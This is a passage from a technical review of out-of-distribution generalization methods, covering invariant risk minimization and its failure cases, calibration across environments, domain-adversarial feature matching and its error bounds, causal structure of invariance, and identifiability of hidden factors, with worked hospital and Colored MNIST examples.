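The theorem's conditions are stronger than necessary in the running example. With d = 2 and r = 1, the theorem requires more than three hospitals, although two are enough. The diversity condition also fails for any number of hospitals, because it must rule out every v other than β, and the zero predictor satisfies the constraint in all of them. IRM still succeeds because it also minimises the risk, a step the theorem doesn't use.

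Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, criticise the theorem for this gap between the constraint and the objective. The theorem does not specify the rank of the solution to the IRM problem. They also point out that for images, where d is the number of pixels and Φ keeps comparatively few dimensions, the required number of environments is of order d.

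### Too few environments

In the running example, two hospitals are no longer enough if they differ in both the offset and the noise in Y. Suppose the first has no offset and the usual noise, while in the second the offset has mean square s = 2 and Y contains an extra independent term with mean square t = 1. This is the case in which DRIG approached b = 1/3. The difference between the two hospitals' values of E[f(Y − f)] is now b(1 − b)t − b²s, which is zero at b = 1/3 as well as at b = 0. The predictor with a ≈ 0.77 and b = 1/3 therefore has no penalty, and its risks are 0.57 and 1.23, compared with 1 and 2 for the causal predictor. Its IRMv1 objective is therefore lower than the causal predictor's for every λ.

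With Gaussian variables, the full two-level constraint doesn't exclude this predictor either, since E[Y | f] = f in both hospitals. But at a new hospital with s = 8 and t = 0, its risk is 1.45, compared with 1 for the causal predictor. A third training hospital rules it out unless s = 2t there.

Rosenfeld and colleagues study a classification model in which the label is +1 or −1 and the input is a linear function of hidden features. Some of these features, the stable ones, have the same joint distribution with the label in every environment. The other dₑ features, called environmental, are Gaussian with variance σₑ² and with mean μₑ when the label is +1 and −μₑ when it is −1. Both μₑ and σₑ² depend on the environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that, with E training environments and mild conditions on their diversity, the best invariant predictor, which uses only the stable features, solves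 the IRM problem if and only if E > dₑ.

IRM fails below the threshold because a classifier can use the environmental features and still satisfy the constraint. For a weighted sum p · z of these features, with |p| = 1, the best coefficient for predicting the label is twice the sum's mean divided by its variance, or 2p · μₑ/σₑ². If there are no more environments than environmental features and the vectors μₑ are linearly independent, some p makes this coefficient the same in every environment. Adding p · z to the stable features then satisfies the constraint, and it lowers the training risk because p · z adds information about the label.

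Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that, below the threshold, satisfies the constraint using environmental features alone. It makes fewer errors than the best invariant predictor in every training environment where those features are informative enough.

### A nonlinear solution that behaves like ERM elsewhere

In the linear model, each new environment removes possible solutions. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar result for nonlinear representations, and Rosenfeld and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the number of environments alone is enough.

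The input can be any invertible function of the hidden features. The construction places a ball around the mean of each class in each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of that class's data from that environment. The representation outputs only the stable features inside these balls and all features outside them, where the classifier uses them as ERM would.

The fraction of training data outside the balls shrinks exponentially with the number of environmental features. With 100 such features and one choice of radius covered by the theorem, it is at most about four in a million. The IRMv1 penalty is therefore tiny too, and the few points outside have a lower risk than under the best invariant predictor. In a new environment whose means are far enough from all the training means, almost every point falls outside the balls, so the predictor matches ERM. If the correlation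 between environmental features and label also reverses strongly enough, nearly all its predictions are wrong.

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM fundamentally does not improve on ERM in this setting. The theorem supports a weaker claim: it proves that a bad, nearly feasible solution exists, but not that gradient descent finds it. This rules out a guarantee based only on a small penalty and a low training risk. The same construction works against risk extrapolation and several other alternatives to IRM.

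### Two bits that defeat IRMv1

On Colored MNIST, IRMv1 reached 66.9% test accuracy, while a network that saw only grey images reached 73.0%. But Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for IRMv1 using the test environment. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced each example to two bits to find out when the method works.

The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The bits X₁ and X₂ represent the digit's shape and colour. Each equals Y, except that X₁ flips with probability α and X₂ with probability β. Only β differs between environments. By symmetry, we need only consider predictors that output p when both bits are +1, q when X₁ = +1 and X₂ = −1, and the negatives of these values for the opposite inputs. A predictor ignores the colour if p = q.

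Under squared loss, E[f(Y − f)] is linear in β. If it is zero in two environments, the coefficient of β must be zero, which gives

(p − q)((1 − 2α)(p + q) − 1) = 0.

The first factor is zero for predictors that ignore colour. The second gives additional solutions, with p + q = 1/(1 − 2α). For α = 0.25, as in the original Colored MNIST, these are not real numbers, so the only solutions to IRMv1 are the intended one and the zero predictor. Real solutions exist when 8α(1 − α) ≤ 1, which for α below one half means α is at most about 0.146. IRMv1's success on the original dataset therefore depended on how many labels were wrong.

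Kamath and colleagues set α = 0.1 and train on two environments, with β = 0.2 and β = 0.25. As λ grows, the IRMv1 solution approaches p = 0.956 and q = 0.294, whereas the full two-level problem gives p = q = 0.8. The table below shows half the mean squared error in the two training environments and in a test environment with the colour reversed.

| Predictor | β = 0.2 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.9 (test) |
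|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, full two-level problem | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, λ → ∞ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on colour even more than ERM does. Training environments with other values of β below 0.28 would not change this, because the unwanted solution has zero penalty for every β. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on the corresponding version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer with a network that processed shape and colour separately.

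Even solving the full IRM problem can give a predictor with a higher worst-case risk than necessary. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments in which each of two features, used alone, gives the same conditional mean of the label everywhere, but no predictor satisfying the constraint can use both. Predicting from the first feature gives a risk of 0.47 in every environment. Predicting from the second gives a lower risk in some environments and a higher one in others. If training includes only environments where the second feature gives the lower risk, IRM chooses that feature, although its worst-case risk is higher.

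Sampling error causes a further problem, because conditional means estimated from finite data are never exactly equal across environments. In one example with three environments, changing the flip probabilities by at most 0.005 made IRMv1 converge to the zero predictor as λ → ∞. So λ must stay finite, and may increase only as the sample grows.

For the full problem, suppose inputs and labels take finitely many values, and their probabilities are analytic functions of some parameters, as in the two-bit example. Then almost any two environments have the same set of invariant predictors as the whole family. (An analytic function equals a power series near every point, so its values in a small region determine it elsewhere.) If the probabilities are only continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not determine this set.

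### Calibration in every environment

The two-bit failure arises because IRMv1 imposes only one equation per environment, E[f(Y − f)] = 0. When the bits disagree, the predictor outputs ±0.29, while the mean label has the same sign but a magnitude of 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other. When the bits agree, the output is slightly too large in magnitude in both environments. The two errors cancel in the expectation for each environment.

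A predictor f is calibrated if E[Y | f(X) = h] = h for every value h it outputs. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) proposes requiring calibration in every environment. If a predictor meets this requirement, the conditional mean of the target given the prediction is the same in all environments. Conversely, if this conditional mean is the same in all environments, replacing each prediction with it gives a calibrated predictor whose mean squared error is no higher in any environment. Calibration in every environment is therefore equivalent to the full IRM constraint, up to a relabelling of the outputs, when the representation is the prediction itself.

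In the two-bit example, only the predictor that ignores colour and the constant predictor are calibrated in both environments. For linear predictors in the Gaussian running example, the IRMv1 condition already implies calibration, because E[Y | f] is a multiple of f and one equation determines that multiple.

Wald and colleagues prove two results about calibration for linear predictors and Gaussian features. In classification where the label affects all the features, calibration in more than 2k environments forces the coefficients of the k spurious features to zero. In regression with c causes and k spurious effects, calibration in more than max(c + 2, k) environments forces the coefficients of the spurious effects to zero and those of the causes to their causal values. Both results assume mild diversity conditions and unlimited data.

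A network can be trained with an added penalty called CLOvE, which is zero exactly when the classifier is calibrated in every training environment. A simpler alternative is to transform a trained model's predictions with the increasing function that minimises the highest mean squared error across environments. This is group DRO over a single function of one variable, so it uses robust optimisation to approximate invariance of the conditional mean.

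On satellite images from regions not seen in training, the adjustment raised an ERM network's accuracy in the worst region from 32.6% to 37.2%, and fine-tuning with CLOvE raised it to 44.2%. On tissue images from an unseen hospital, CLOvE raised average accuracy from 66.7% to 75.8%, but ERM's results had a standard deviation of 14 points over only four runs. Wald and colleagues regard their linear theorems as motivation for these methods rather than a full justification.

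### Labels that the stable features determine

IRM can also fail because its constraint excludes too few classifiers. In ordinary image classification, an animal's shape usually determines its label, and the background adds no information about the label once the shape is known. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call features like shape fully informative. A classifier that gives some weight to the background but still labels every training image correctly is optimal in every training environment, so it satisfies the IRM constraint under the 0–1 loss, however many training environments there are.

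In their linear model, this does no harm if every combination of stable and spurious features that occurs at test time also lies in the training range, and ERM and IRM then both succeed. Both fail if the spurious features leave their training range. If the stable features may leave their training range, the impossibility theorem of Ahuja and colleagues applies.

Their remedy uses the information bottleneck, the principle that a representation should keep only the information about the input that it needs for prediction. Among the accurate predictors that satisfy the IRM constraint, they choose the one whose output has the lowest entropy, a measure of how spread out its distribution is. Suppose the spurious features are a linear function of the stable ones plus independent noise with mean zero. A classifier that uses the spurious features has this noise in its output before thresholding. Replacing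 the noise with its mean lowers the entropy and keeps the predictions on the training data correct, so the minimum-entropy solution ignores the noise. The guarantee still requires the stable features to stay within their training range.

The bottleneck cannot always replace the IRM constraint. If a spurious feature carries information about the label that the stable features lack, as colour does in Colored MNIST, a classifier trained with the bottleneck alone may use that feature because it is simpler. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the combined method succeeds in both of their settings, under separate conditions for each, and recommend it when the setting is unknown.

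In practice, the method that combines the bottleneck with IRM adds the variance of the output to the IRMv1 objective. On a simulated task with fully informative features and three environments, ERM had an error rate of 42%, IRMv1 had 45%, and the bottleneck methods with and without the IRM penalty both had 0%. With six environments, the bottleneck method without the IRM penalty had an error rate of 2%, but the combined method had 43%. The theorem assumes an exact solution to the constrained problem, so it does not guarantee that a weighted sum of penalties will work as well.

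Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compare how much data ERM and IRM need, and find that the comparison depends on how the data are generated. Under covariate shift, ERM's solution already satisfies the IRM constraint, so IRM has no advantage with unlimited data. IRM did no better than ERM on a version of Colored MNIST with covariate shift, but did much better on the original version. They also relax the constraint to hold only approximately, and bound the sample size at which the worst-case risk comes close to its value with unlimited data.

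### Conditioning on the label instead

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes MRI, a method that keeps the mean prediction for a given label equal across environments, whereas IRM keeps the mean label for a given prediction equal.

In the running example, if every laboratory's offset averages zero, the mean of aX₁ + bX₂ given Y is (a/2 + b)Y in all hospitals, so MRI's condition permits any linear predictor. If the average offsets differ, the condition forces b = 0. If X₁ varies more in one hospital than in another, even the causal predictor violates the condition, because the mean of X₁ given Y changes. MRI is therefore suited to cases where the stable features have the same distribution given the label in every environment, as the digit shapes do in Colored MNIST.

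On two versions of that dataset, the practical form of MRI had cross-entropy test risks of 0.64 and 0.29, close to a reference model's 0.58 and 0.24. IRMv1 had test risks of 0.69 and 0.47 with the same optimisation method, which adaptively enforces the constraint more strongly. With a simple penalty instead, IRMv1 had a risk of 0.69 in both training and testing on both versions. A model that gives every image a probability of one half has the same risk, so IRMv1 had apparently collapsed to a constant predictor.

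### When IRM minimises the worst-case risk

*Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Toyota and Fukumizu, 2023) proves that the two-level problem minimises a worst-case risk for nonlinear predictors, which none of the results above shows directly. The proof uses the uncertainty set of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, which fixes only the conditional distribution of Y given some of the features. We write X₁ for these features and X₂ for the others, where both may now be vectors.

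Toyota and Fukumizu use a stricter constraint than the original one, requiring the whole conditional distribution of Y given Φ(X) to be the same in all environments. Under squared loss, every solution of the resulting problem minimises the worst-case risk if four conditions hold:

- Every continuous representation that satisfies the constraint in the training environments also satisfies it throughout the uncertainty set.
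- The training environments together cover all possible values of X₁.
- The representation has more dimensions than X₁.
- The conditional density of Y given X₁ is continuous.

For cross-entropy, the last condition becomes that X₁ never determines the label with certainty. This excludes fully informative features, the case for which Ahuja and colleagues introduced the bottleneck.

The main step of the proof shows that an allowed representation can depend only on X₁. Suppose it took different values at two points with the same X₁ but different X₂. The uncertainty set contains a distribution in which X₂ takes the first value when Y lies in some range and the second value otherwise, and another with the two values swapped. The representation's value at the first point then implies that Y is in the range under one distribution and outside it under the other, which violates the constraint.

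IRM therefore chooses among functions of X₁, of which E[Y | X₁] has the lowest training risk. E[Y | X₁] also has the lowest worst-case risk, by the argument of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues. The example with two interchangeable features does not contradict the theorem, because the example's family of environments is much smaller than this uncertainty set.

The first condition is the main difficulty. Toyota and Fukumizu know of no general requirement on the training environments that would ensure it for their uncertainty set, and the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues shows how it can fail even in a linear model. The theorem also assumes that the two-level problem is solved exactly, and it does not cover IRMv1. Fixing the conditional distribution of Y given X₁ excludes changes in the target's noise, which the original form of IRM can tolerate.

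Recent work tries to depend less on a given set of environments. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) extrapolates from the training distributions. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) gives IRM a different kind of penalty, and describes an earlier method, ZIN, that uses auxiliary information to learn how to divide the data into environments.

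*Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (2026) applies an IRM penalty to models that generate the outcomes a different treatment would have produced. Its theorem bounds the excess risk over the best invariant generator in the chosen class, including the risk added by enforcing the constraint. Because the theorem compares only invariant models, it does not establish whether a model outside the class would have a lower worst-case risk.

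*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) uses an algorithm called Neural-TR to compute the worst-case risk of a given predictor, with IRM as one of the test cases. An analyst can then evaluate the predictor that IRMv1 returned without assuming that it solves the two-level problem.

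## Representations whose distribution is the same in every environment

IRM constrains the relation between the learned features and the target. An older approach requires only that the features have the same distribution in every environment. Checking this needs no labels, so a learner can also enforce it between labelled training data and unlabelled test data.

The best-known method is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which Ganin and colleagues introduced in 2016. An encoder turns each input into features, a classifier predicts the label from those features, and a discriminator predicts the input's environment from the same features. Training adjusts the encoder to lower the classifier's error and raise the discriminator's error. If training succeeds, the discriminator predicts the environment no better than chance.

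The usual justification is the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, test error ≤ training error + ½D + λ, applied to the features instead of the inputs. The encoder is trained to reduce D, and the discriminator is used to estimate it. Ben-David and colleagues show that, with equally many examples from two environments, a divergence of this kind equals 2(1 − 2q), where q is the error rate of the best discriminator in the class. It is 0 if the best discriminator can only guess and 2 if it is always right. Finding the best discriminator is intractable for most classes, so in practice the divergence is estimated with a trained network, and the estimate can be too low.

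### The bound as a worst case over a ball

Suppose that the labelling rule is the same in both environments and belongs to the class H of classifiers, so that λ = 0. A classifier h then has an error of at most its training error plus r on every test distribution with ½D ≤ r. If the labelling rule can change, the uncertainty set also needs a limit on λ. For a training distribution P,

maximum test error of h, over all Q with ½D(P, Q) ≤ r and λ(P, Q) ≤ l, ≤ training error of h + r + l.

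This bounds a worst-case risk, as in DRO. But the added amount r + l is the same for every classifier, so with fixed features, minimising the bound gives the ERM solution. DRO enlarges the ball until it contains the test distribution. Feature matching instead changes the features to bring the two distributions close enough that a small ball is sufficient.

The divergence ½D is an integral probability metric. Each metric in this family is the largest difference between E_P[g] and E_Q[g] over some class of functions g. If the class consists of all functions with slope at most 1, the metric is the Wasserstein distance of order 1. If it consists of the functions that equal 1 where two classifiers in H disagree and 0 elsewhere, the metric is ½D. In a ball of radius r, the expected value of any function in the class can rise by at most r, which gives both the Wasserstein bound and the one above.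 Husain's *Distributional Robustness with IPMs and links to Regularization and GANs* studies DRO for all metrics in this family and relates it to regularisation.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) builds the ball from the losses themselves. The ball contains every distribution with a bounded second moment under which no available decision has an expected loss more than ε above its sample average. Changes that leave all these losses the same or lower them do not count towards ε. There is no λ, because the losses already include the labels. The radius needed to cover sampling error shrinks at about 1/√N for N observations, whereas standard calibrations of a Wasserstein ball shrink only at N^(−1/d) in d > 2 dimensions. As with other balls, one cannot tell from the sample how large ε must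 be to cover a real shift.

### The term that depends on test labels

Without test labels, a learner cannot check λ, the lowest joint error in training and test. Suppose two new hospitals have patients with exactly the same inputs as those in training. One labels them by the training rule f, and the other gives every patient the opposite label. D is zero for both hospitals, and their unlabelled data are identical. But λ is 0 for the first, provided H contains f, and 1 for the second, because every classifier is wrong on each patient in either training or test.

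λ also depends on the representation, and matching can increase it. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example with a single input x:

- In training, x is uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 if x > −1/2.
- At test, x is uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 if x < 3/2.

The rule "1 if x is between −1/2 and 3/2" is correct in both environments, so λ = 0. An encoder that adds 1 to negative inputs and subtracts 1 from positive ones makes the feature uniform between 0 and 1 in both environments. But label 1 then corresponds to the upper half of the interval in training and the lower half at test. The training and test error rates of any classifier that uses this feature therefore add up to 1, so a classifier with no training errors is wrong on every test example. Arjovsky and colleagues make the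 same general criticism, that users of the bound often treat λ as a constant although it changes with the representation.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the labelling functions of the two environments. This term is zero when covariate shift holds for the features. In the example, covariate shift holds for x but not for the features.

The bound is stated for any class H, but it requires the labelling functions to belong to H. Suppose H contains only the two constant classifiers, and everyone is healthy in training and ill at test. Any two classifiers in H disagree equally often in training and at test, so the divergence is zero. One rule labels both groups correctly, so the difference between the labelling functions is also zero. Since "always healthy" makes no training errors, the bound implies that it makes no test errors either,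 although it is wrong about everyone at test.

### Different label frequencies force errors

No encoder can avoid this problem if the label frequencies differ, whereas a different encoder could have avoided it in the interval example. Suppose that half the patients in the training hospital are ill, compared with nine in ten in the test hospital. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both hospitals, any classifier that uses them predicts illness at the same rate in both. Its error rate in each hospital is at least the difference between this rate and the true frequency of illness, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

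A classifier with no training errors thus has a test accuracy of at most 60%. Arjovsky and colleagues use the same frequencies but give a limit of 20%, which the argument does not support. Matching causes the test errors, because if the input determines the label by the same rule in every environment, a classifier that learns this rule without matching makes none.

Zhao and colleagues prove a version that also covers imperfect matching. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions that runs from 0 to 1. Let J_Y be this distance between the two label distributions, and J_Z the distance between the two feature distributions. If J_Y ≥ J_Z, then

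training error + test error ≥ ½(J_Y − J_Z)².

The predictions are a function of the features, so the distance between the prediction distributions in the two environments is at most J_Z. Within one environment, the distance between the distributions of predictions and true labels is at most the square root of the error rate. By the triangle inequality, J_Y is at most J_Z plus the square roots of the two error rates, and squaring gives the result. For the two hospitals with perfect matching, this bound gives 0.07, far below the 0.4 from the direct argument.

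Equal label frequencies do not guarantee success. In the interval example, both labels are equally common, so the lower bound is zero, but the sum of errors is 1.

Zhao and colleagues used DANN to transfer digit classifiers between three image collections with different label frequencies. Test accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations, then gradually declined while training accuracy kept rising. This fits the lower bound, but the same pattern could arise if the encoder matched the wrong classes to each other, as in the interval example.

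*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that one should match the distribution of the features across environments separately for each label, which lets their overall distribution change with the label frequencies.

### New environments near mixtures of the training ones

A learner with no data from the test environment can only match the training environments to one another. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues, 2019) shows that if the divergence between any two training environments is at most ε, so is the divergence between any two mixtures of them. This holds because, for any event, the difference in probability between two mixtures is a weighted average of the differences between pairs of environments.

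Now take a new environment whose divergence from the nearest mixture is γ. By the triangle inequality, its divergence from the pooled training data is at most ε + γ, and the bound of Ben-David and colleagues becomes

test error ≤ pooled training error + ½(ε + γ) + λ.

Albuquerque and colleagues use the difference between labelling functions instead of λ, so their bound has the same gap as the one it builds on. Their method trains one discriminator per environment to distinguish that environment from all the others, instead of one for every pair.

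Matching reduces ε, but the training data contain no information about γ. Albuquerque and colleagues recommend collecting data from many different environments, because a new environment is more likely to lie close to a mixture of them. More diverse environments also tend to have a larger ε before matching, so the encoder has more differences to remove.

If the new environment is exactly a mixture of the training environments, group DRO already covers it without matching any features. The mixture lemma is still used, though. For example, *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) starts from it and adds a margin-based term for environments with unequal class sizes.

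### Matching in the running example

In the running example, let all variables be Gaussian and let v be the variance of X₁, which has been 1 so far. A linear feature aX₁ + bX₂ has mean zero and variance

(a + b)²v + b²(2 + s).

If the hospitals differ only in the laboratory offset s, the variance is the same in every hospital only when b = 0. Matching the distributions then keeps X₁ and discards the laboratory reading, as intended.

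Suppose instead that no laboratory has an offset, but v is 1 in one hospital and 2 in the other. The relation between X₁ and Y is still the same, but the feature has the same variance in both hospitals only if a + b = 0. It must therefore be a multiple of X₂ − X₁ = e + n, which does not depend on X₁. The best predictor based on this feature has risks of 1.5 and 2.5, whereas ERM has a risk of 0.5 in both hospitals. If the offset also changes, from 0 to 2, no nonzero linear feature has the same distribution in both, and the only remaining predictor is the constant zero. Its risks are 2 and 3, compared with 1 in both hospitals for the causal predictor.

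A feature can also have the same distribution in both hospitals by coincidence. If v = 1 and s = 2 in one hospital, and v = 2 and s = 0 in the other, then 0.41X₁ + X₂ has variance 6 in both. But the best coefficient for predicting Y from it is 0.40 in the first hospital and 0.64 in the second.

The table gives the most predictive linear feature that satisfies each of three invariance conditions.

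| What differs between the hospitals | Same distribution of the feature | Same distribution of the feature given Y | Same distribution of Y given the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset (s = 0 and 2) | X₁ | X₁ | X₁ |
| Variance of X₁ (v = 1 and 2) | X₂ − X₁ | X₂ | (X₁ + X₂)/2 |
| Both | none | none | X₁ |

The distribution of X₁ still differs between environments after conditioning on the target, because its mean given Y is Yv/(v + 1), which depends on v. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a similar result for classification with a discrete input and a fixed but noisy labelling rule. If only the distribution of the input changes, then for almost every pair of environments, no informative representation has the same distribution given the label in both, even though the label depends on the input in the same way.

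### How the causal structure decides which invariance to use

The third condition is right for the running example because X₁ is a cause of Y, but it can be wrong for other problems. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) works out when each condition is appropriate.

Wang and Veitch give the example of a network that screened photos of the retina for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. Lighting, camera wear and the use of eye drops affected the photos. They call a hidden influence on the input spurious if it is statistically associated with the label but does not cause it. Lighting would be associated with the label if, for instance, staff left the light on more often for patients with poor eyesight. In their model, the association comes from an unobserved common cause of the label and the spurious factor. Only the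 distribution of this common cause differs between environments.

The goal is a representation whose value would stay the same if the spurious factor had a different value. It can then depend only on the stable part of the input, which the spurious factor does not affect. Wang and Veitch prove that exactly three types of causal structure fit this description, and that each implies a different invariance for such a representation:

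| Causal structure | Example | Implied invariance | Prediction in a new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label causes the stable part of the input | Eye disease from photos | Features given the label | Risk changes only with the label frequencies |
| The common cause affects the label, but not the stable part of the input | Whether readers find a product review helpful | Features | No guarantee without further assumptions |
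| The stable part of the input consists of the label's direct causes | Disease from medical tests | Label given the features | The same predictor is optimal everywhere |

Matching the overall feature distribution is therefore appropriate for the product reviews. But invariance there does not guarantee anything about prediction, because the common cause can change the relation between the features and the label in any way, even if the features do not change.

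For the eye photos, the risk in a new clinic is the average of the risks for patients with and without the disease, weighted by the label frequencies in that clinic. If these frequencies can be anything, the worst-case risk is the higher of the two. Group DRO with the labels as groups can minimise it, so in this case label-conditional invariance reduces a shift in the images to a shift in the label frequencies.

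The running example has the same structure as the medical tests if a hidden factor, such as age, affects both X₁ and the laboratory offset and is distributed differently in different hospitals. X₁ then has a different distribution in each hospital but the same relation to Y.

The implications hold in only one direction, because a representation can satisfy the appropriate condition in the training environments and still depend on the spurious factor. Enforcing the wrong condition can strengthen this dependence.

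IRM suits the medical tests but usually not the eye photos, because no single classifier for the photos is optimal when label frequencies change. Wang and Veitch point out that Colored MNIST has the same structure as the eye photos. On a simplified version, IRM failed once they let the label frequencies differ between environments. Reweighting the examples so that every environment has the same label frequencies fixes this. They report that IRM users often do this without documenting it, although it changes the assumed causal structure.

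The theory may also explain why, in experiments by Tachet des Combes and colleagues, matching the representation's distribution given the label consistently beat matching its overall distribution. Wang and Veitch attribute this to the benchmarks, in which the label mostly causes the input. They offer this explanation in hindsight and do not test it by comparing benchmarks with different causal structures.

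Data augmentation can avoid the need to choose between conditions. If one can transform each input to show every possible value of the spurious factor, and require the representation to stay the same across these versions, the result is the best representation that ignores the factor, whatever the causal structure. In practice the spurious factors are unknown, and a careless transformation can change the label. For example, changing a bird's colour can change which species the image shows.

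### Separate terms for label frequencies and features

Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, bound the test risk when both the label frequencies and the features within each class change. Let π(c) and π′(c) be the frequencies of class c in training and test, R_c the training risk within the class, and W_c the Wasserstein distance between its training and test features. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance between features, then

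test risk ≤ training risk + Σ_c |π′(c) − π(c)| R_c + L Σ_c π′(c) W_c.

This follows because the test risk within class c is at most R_c + L·W_c. Averaging over classes with the test frequencies π′(c) gives Σ_c π′(c)R_c plus the last term of the bound. Replacing π′(c) with π(c) in this sum gives the training risk, and the middle term accounts for the difference.

Unlike the bound with λ, this one can stay small when both kinds of shift occur at once. Matching the features within each class removes the last term, and a low training risk in every class keeps the middle term small even if the class frequencies change a lot. The bound can still be loose. Suppose the training risk is 0.05 for ill patients and 0.10 for healthy ones, the features within each class do not change, and the share of ill patients rises from 50% to 90%. The bound gives 0.075 + 0.06 = 0.135, but the actual test risk is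 0.055, because the class that becomes more common has the lower risk. The distances W_c, like λ, depend on test labels.

Yeom and colleagues therefore replace the average distance with quantities that can be computed during training. Their second theorem bounds the average distance by the sum of an alignment loss, the spread of the features within classes, and the diameter of the feature space. But no Wasserstein distance can exceed the diameter, and the other two quantities are never negative, so the bound holds however badly the features are aligned. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that reducing the alignment loss reduces the shift. Their training method, RC-ALIGN, combines this loss with ordinary classification and holds out one training environment at a time. The support for the alignment loss comes from their experiments, in which they report that RC-ALIGN outperforms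 earlier methods on standard benchmarks and on data with rare classes.

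## Recovering the hidden factors behind the data

None of the invariance conditions so far requires a representation to contain the actual quantities that produced the data. Disentanglement does. It starts from a model in which each observation, such as an image, is

x = g(z).

The vector z = (z₁, …, z_d) contains the hidden factors, and g is an unknown function called the decoder. An encoder maps an observation x to a learned vector ẑ. Identifiability theory concerns how closely ẑ must match z when the learned model reproduces the distribution of the observations exactly.

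### Three levels of identifiability

Suppose each image shows a dot with horizontal position h, vertical position v and brightness c. The table gives a possible ẑ at each level.

| Level | What remains unknown | Possible ẑ |
|---|---|---|
| Affine | An invertible linear map and an offset | (h + v, h − v, c + 2h + 1) |
| Block, with position as one block and brightness as the other | An invertible function within each block | (h + v³, v, c³) |
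| Component-wise | The order of the factors and an invertible function of each | (eᵛ, −h, 2c) |

The level of recovery needed depends on how ẑ will be used. If the target is a linear function of the factors, affine recovery is enough, because a linear predictor on ẑ can do as well as one on z. But affine recovery doesn't reveal which part of ẑ carries the brightness, so it isn't enough for dropping the brightness on the grounds that its relation to the target may change.

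### Independence is not enough

Searching for statistically independent coordinates recovers independent factors if g is linear and at most one factor is Gaussian. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proves that this method fails for a general g.

To see why, let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard Gaussian variables. Then (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent standard Gaussian variables. A decoder that undoes this rotation and then applies g produces the same distribution of images. No amount of data can distinguish the two models, even though each coordinate in the second mixes both factors. The argument extends to other continuous distributions, because one can transform each factor into a Gaussian variable, rotate, and transform back.

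*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) describes two ways to recover the hidden factors. One is to add statistical information, such as an auxiliary variable, several views of the same object, or interventions. The other is to restrict the decoder.

### How environments help

The environment label can serve as the auxiliary variable. In the Gaussian example, suppose a second environment gives z₁ variance 4 and leaves z₂ at variance 1. The rotated coordinates have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 there, so requiring independence in both environments rules out the rotation. If both variances had doubled instead, the second environment would not have ruled it out.

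Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, turn this idea into a general result and a method called iVAE. They assume that all environments share the decoder, that the factors are independent within each environment, and that zᵢ has a density in environment e proportional to

qᵢ(zᵢ) exp(λᵢ(e) · Tᵢ(zᵢ)).

Tᵢ is a vector of k statistics. For a Gaussian factor whose mean and variance both change, it consists of zᵢ and zᵢ².

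Now divide the density of an image in environment e by its density in a reference environment 0. Everything that does not depend on the environment cancels, including the effect of the unknown decoder. The logarithm of the ratio is

Σᵢ (λᵢ(e) − λᵢ(0)) · Tᵢ(zᵢ) + constant.

Any learned model that fits both environments must give the same ratio. With dk + 1 environments that differ enough, one can solve these equations to express the true statistics as an affine function of the learned ones.

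If the factors are Gaussian and only their means change, the statistics are the factors themselves, so the factors are identifiable up to an affine map. If the variances change too, both zᵢ and zᵢ² must be linear combinations of the learned coordinates and their squares, plus a constant. Squaring a combination of several coordinates would create products of different coordinates, which are not allowed terms. Each zᵢ therefore depends on a single learned coordinate, so the factors are identifiable component-wise.

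### Invariance as a route to the factors

iVAE relies on what changes between environments. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, start from what stays the same, and present 30 existing identifiability results as special cases of one theorem.

Their central concept is an invariance property, which specifies what two or more datasets have in common about some group A of the hidden factors. Formally, it is a map ι that sends equivalent versions of these factors, z_A, to the same point. If two cameras film the same object, ι is the identity, because the factors visible to both have the same values. If the datasets come from different interventions, ι returns the distribution of z_A. The definition requires that ι(z_A) be the same in all these datasets, and that this equality fail for any smooth function of the factors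 that depends on a factor outside A.

The encoder reserves some coordinates for A, as many as A has factors, and must meet two requirements:

- **Invariance:** the reserved coordinates have the same ι in all the datasets concerned.
- **Sufficiency:** the reserved coordinates keep all the information about z_A.

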